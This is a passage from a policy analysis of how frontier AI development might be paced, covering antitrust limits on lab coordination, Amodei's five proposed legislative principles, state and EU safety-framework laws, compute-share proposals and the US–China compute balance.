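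Each lab can still raise its own share, even after seeing a rival do it, because the law punishes agreements, not decisions that are merely similar. A public offer such as "We will go to 30% if you do" is riskier, since regulators could treat it as an invitation to collude. Testing rivals with small steps is therefore legally safest when nobody spells out the bargain. Labs probably have more freedom to agree on how to test for a dangerous capability, which looks like ordinary standard-setting, than to agree to stop when they find one.

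Labs also have trouble finding out what is allowed. American agencies have withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Just Security notes that companies can ask for an official opinion but often wait months for an answer.

The legal risk has already produced a lawsuit. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), published nine days after the September 12 statements, describes a suit alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, but a lab's lawyers now have a reason to discourage even those.

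AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation or agencies need to issue clearer guidance.

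The critics reasonably object that a broad antitrust exemption could also protect an agreement to hold back better products or keep prices high. A law that set a minimum safety share would avoid this problem, because companies don't conspire with each other by obeying the same statute. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for such a law.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

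In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support." On November 30, in his second essay, he proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. The descriptions in the table draw on the passages Lifland quotes and on Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

| Principle | What the law would require | Design |
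|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | A lab assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents | Standing requirement with no limit on speed |
| **Testing and auditing** | Government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models, and the government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable | Standing requirement to test, with a trigger for the block |
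| **Embedded evaluators** | Outside evaluators get roughly the access employees have | Standing requirement with no limit on speed |
| **Speed limit** | A lab waits perhaps 60–90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models | Standing limit with a capability condition |
| **Pacing the frontier** | An agency blocks training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Trigger |

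None of the five is a ramp or requires a lab to spend a particular amount on safety. The speed limit comes closest, because an agency could lengthen the wait substantially over time. If it did so as models improved, the result would be a gradual restriction on permission, like the one annawang proposed.

The speed limit is a mixture because the wait is fixed, but somebody has to judge which models it covers. A lab might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Suppose "significantly greater" means at least five points on a capability index. If regulators compared each model only with the one before, a lab that gained three points a month could put a new model to work on research every month and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one that had already completed a wait. After two months, the lab's newest model would be six points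 ahead, and the wait would apply.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the wait to begin only when a lab releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarizes his argument that if a lab can't trust a model with customers, it certainly should not use the model to build its successor. Patel's rule would have a large effect on Anthropic, which has paused general releases of new frontier models. Those models could not help with capabilities research until Anthropic released them.

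In September, Amodei proposed two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development, a limit on compute for capabilities research and a system of capability thresholds. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland favors compute caps, for the reasons Westover gave, but thinks the government should also be able to block dangerous models, since even flawed official judgments are better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

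Parekh describes the power to block training, together with the thresholds, as close to a license to train. The rule would bind every American lab, though not labs in China. A pause would therefore no longer let a domestic rival take the lead, which is a problem voluntary triggers can't solve.

### What happens to a lab that breaks its own framework

State laws already give safety frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a covered company fails to publish a framework, breaks its own, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

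Rewriting a framework is still much safer for a company than breaking it, because the company doesn't need anyone's approval and the statute does not stop it from weakening a promise. The company then has 30 days to publish the change. OpenAI released Astra at most five weeks after first suspecting a Critical capability, so a similar episode could be almost over before the public learns that the rules have changed.

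The penalty for a breach is also small. Anthropic spends on compute at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, or $1 million about every 13 minutes. A lab would probably worry more about a public finding that it had broken its promise than about the fine.

A company can also keep its most demanding promises out of the document the law covers. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed the pause clause from the voluntary policy, and the law did not prevent the change.

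New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's model closely, so a lab that broke or rewrote its framework would be in much the same legal position as in California. Labs must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit would matter most for a gradual commitment, since a shortfall may show up only in the lab's internal accounts.

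All three laws mostly let the company decide what to promise, which may discourage precise promises. An attorney general could fairly easily prove that a lab had promised a safety share of 20% and reached only 15%, but it would be much harder to prove that a lab lacked a "strong argument" for a model's safety. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a lab to avoid numbers, which a ramp requires.

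### Does any law require a threshold, a pause or a safety share?

SB 53 comes close to requiring thresholds. A company's framework must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. But the company chooses the thresholds, and the law doesn't require it to stop when a model reaches one.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by barring developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that rule.

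The European Union has the nearest thing to a legally backed pause clause. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code must define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, and it may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company makes that judgment itself, but fines under the act can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company earning revenue all year at OpenAI's rate in the second quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $800 million.

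No law requires AI labs to devote a set share of their compute to safety. The most specific proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, which would pair the 25% minimum for published safety research with a rule that at least 70% of compute must go to serving outside customers, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The 70% minimum limits how much compute a lab can take from its customers to meet the safety requirement.

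Congress has passed nothing comparable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws. An earlier House draft would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

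Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a federal AI bill, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Trump has dismissed those calls and could veto a bill. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points and would let federal law displace state rules on frontier AI only where it already covers the same specific matter.

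### Can the United States slow down without China?

A federal law would resolve the competition among American labs but not with China. In September, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He has estimated that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. But he also wrote that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The United States could not gain that much time just by giving up its lead, so his plan depends on China slowing down too.

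In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is compute, and that the lead in months is the wrong measure. The US has about nine times as much compute as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore slow down a lot and still keep pace.

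The same advantage applies to the use of AI. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China. Parrack also expects a steadier pace to prevent some failed training runs and forced pauses, and to give labs time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, a rival could close much of the gap overnight by stealing a model.

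Parrack's figures can also be applied to Larsen and Dean's cap, which would cut an American lab's research compute by a factor of 4.3, slightly more than its 3.5-fold advantage over the Chinese lab. If the Chinese lab kept spending 64% of its compute on capabilities research, the American lab would work at about 90% of the Chinese lab's speed under the square-root relationship, and would lose about one month of its lead a year. If speed were proportional to compute, it would lose about two months a year.

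That would be manageable, but it assumes that the Chinese lab gains nothing by copying. American labs have stayed less than a year ahead despite having far more compute, which suggests that copying helps a lot. Parrack could reply that compute is only now becoming decisive, as AI takes over more of the research. He also considers what would happen if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. Either would shrink the advantage his argument depends on.

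The AI Futures Project accepts part of this case, since slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal. But Lifland thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, which is far longer than the American lead would last, so it would probably require an international agreement. The project therefore disagrees with Amodei mostly about how much time safety research needs.

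An agreement would be hard to reach. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* distinguishes holding back Chinese AI development from making a deal, and notes that Amodei wants both. The deal he proposes would ban some dangerous uses, require tests before release and limit how fast AI improves itself. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the president had rejected broader cooperation.

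Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that an international system that only halts progress is easier to set up than one that also approves further steps. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks approvals would be difficult unless countries shared algorithms and other secrets. A trigger based on safety cases needs such approval, while a cap on compute mainly requires inspectors to count chips and check how companies use them. Even a cap would weaken over time, because better algorithms would make hidden chips more useful. Carlsmith also worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

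Without a deal, China is a bigger problem for a long pause than for a slower pace. More compute helps a lab keep up only while it is still doing research, so Parrack's argument supports a ramp or a moderate cap much better than a trigger that could stop American labs for years.
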